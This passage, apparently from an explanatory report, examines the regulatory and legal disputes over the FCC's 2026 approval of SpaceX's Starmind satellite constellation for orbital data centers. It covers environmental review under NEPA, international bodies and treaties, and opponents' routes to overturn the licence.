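The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith. The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC has to consider telescopes "in the absence of another licensing agency that can take these concerns into account".

The FCC had taken a broader view of its authority before. Its 2022 approval of second-generation Starlink required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation on protecting telescopes. Its debris rules rest on the same broad duty to serve the public interest. The FCC can reasonably answer that debris threatens the satellites it licenses, while reflected sunlight has nothing to do with communications. But if it has no power over brightness, it can't hold SpaceX to the company's goal of magnitude 7, and neither can any other US licensing agency.

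Similarly, nobody is responsible for assessing the total effect of 200,000 re-entries a year on the upper atmosphere. The FAA reviews the environmental effects of launch sites and re-entries, usually one licence at a time. A 2025 executive order told its parent department, the Department of Transportation, to speed up or eliminate such reviews. In Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026), a critic said the FCC had approved the plan "without any thought to the impacts on Earth".

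### The dispute over environmental review

Critics wanted the FCC to study those impacts under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. An agency can still approve a harmful action, but it must publish the effects it expects.

SpaceX told the FCC that NEPA "plainly does not apply to operations in space", citing an exemption that Congress added in 2023 for decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The Center for Space Environmentalism replied that the FCC must review the satellites together with the rockets that carry them. Those rockets would take off from US launch sites and leave soot in the stratosphere above the country, so the Center called the launches "connected actions".

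*Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026) also addressed how the law applies to SpaceX's plan. The three filed it for Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, one of the groups that petitioned for a review in July. Dinah Bear had been general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

SpaceX's argument is hard to accept because of the word "entirely". Some of the effects would reach the United States, where people would see the satellites, telescopes would photograph them and some debris could land. The FCC has a stronger defence in a 2004 Supreme Court ruling that an agency need not study effects it has no power to prevent. If astronomy and the atmosphere are outside its jurisdiction, studying them could not change its decision. Opponents can answer that the FCC does have the power to prevent the harm, because it may refuse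 any licence that does not serve the public interest.

Under rules from 1986, the FCC also exempts most of its licences from detailed environmental review, presuming that a licence will have no significant effect unless someone shows otherwise. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC check whether that presumption still made sense for large satellite constellations.

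The July petition was for a much broader study of orbital data centers as a whole. In *Billionaires want data centers in space*, Hiar (2026) described orbit as "the next environmental battleground". A week later, in *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers*, Udinmwen (2026) suggested that environmental law could delay the satellites. The law had not delayed them by November, when the FCC approved the largest of the proposals without the review.

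### What other countries can do

A US licence affects the sky over every country, but no international body can veto it. *US authorises a million satellites for data centres* (Ilanko, 2026) collected reactions to the approval from scientists in New Zealand. Michele Bannister, a planetary astronomer at the University of Canterbury, called the plan "a blanket transformation to the entire planet's sky". Preeti Cowan, an astronomer at the University of Auckland, warned that the satellites could hide asteroids that threaten Earth, and asked for "clear safeguards".

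The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Governments register their operators' satellites with it, and an operator with an earlier registration generally has priority in disputes over interference. The ITU does not license satellites, limit their number for safety or judge their brightness.

The International Telecommunication Union sets deadlines to discourage governments from registering constellations that never fly. For many types of constellation, an operator has to start using its frequencies within seven years. It then has two more years to deploy 10 percent of the satellites, five to deploy half and seven to deploy them all. The FCC's deadlines for Starmind have the same spacing.

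If an operator misses the 10 percent deadline, the ITU limits its registration to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed. If SpaceX had 5,000 in orbit, for example, it could keep a registration for 50,000. But the ITU can take away only international recognition of the radio frequencies, which is a weak threat to a company that needs radio only as a backup.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, all countries are free to use space and none may claim any part of it as territory. Governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space and act with "due regard" for other countries' interests. A country that expects harmful interference with its own activities can ask for consultations, but the treaty creates no court or regulator to settle the matter.

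In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that it had not seen a significant risk of collision, and the exchange led to no limits on Starlink.

Countries can also claim compensation under a 1972 convention, which requires a government to pay for damage that its country's satellites cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. For damage in orbit, the victim has to prove fault, which would be very difficult if an untracked fragment a centimetre across destroyed a satellite years after the collision that produced it.

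Foreign governments have more control over business on their own territory. Starmind would send its results to the ground through Starlink, which needs permission to operate in each country, so a government could refuse permission or attach conditions. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would apply rules on safety and debris to foreign companies selling space services in the European Union. Such measures could deprive SpaceX of customers, but they could not stop its satellites from passing overhead.

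### Attempts to overturn the approval

Because FCC staff issued the order, opponents normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before they can take it to court. They have 30 days to ask, so the deadline falls in the last week of December 2026. SpaceX can use its licence in the meantime unless the FCC or a court suspends it.

DarkSky International has already used this route against another satellite. On 9 July, the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) licensed one satellite for Reflect Orbital, which wants to use mirrors in space to light parts of the Earth at night. The head of the Space Bureau, the FCC's satellite division, made that decision, and DarkSky then asked the full commission to reverse it, as SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026) reported in August.

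Such requests can take years. Petitions against the FCC's 2022 approval of second-generation Starlinks were still pending in January 2026, according to the FCC. The commissioners also seem unlikely to reverse the Starmind order, since their chairman has called it historic.

The federal appeals court in Washington has sided with the FCC on Starlink twice. In 2022 it rejected a challenge from Viasat, which wanted an environmental review, partly because the court found the risk of a collision with Viasat's satellites too speculative. In 2024 it ruled against DarkSky, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, and upheld the FCC's approval of 7,500 Starlink satellites without a detailed environmental assessment. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more freedom in deciding what an environmental review should cover.

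Starmind's opponents would have a stronger factual case than the challengers in the 2024 ruling. The fleet could be more than 130 times as large as the one in that ruling, with much bigger satellites, and researchers have since published estimates of its effects on telescopes, debris and the atmosphere. Amazon could also show more easily than Viasat did that the fleet threatens its own satellites. On 7 December, Pultarova (2026) reported in *Pollution and collision risks* that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the approval.
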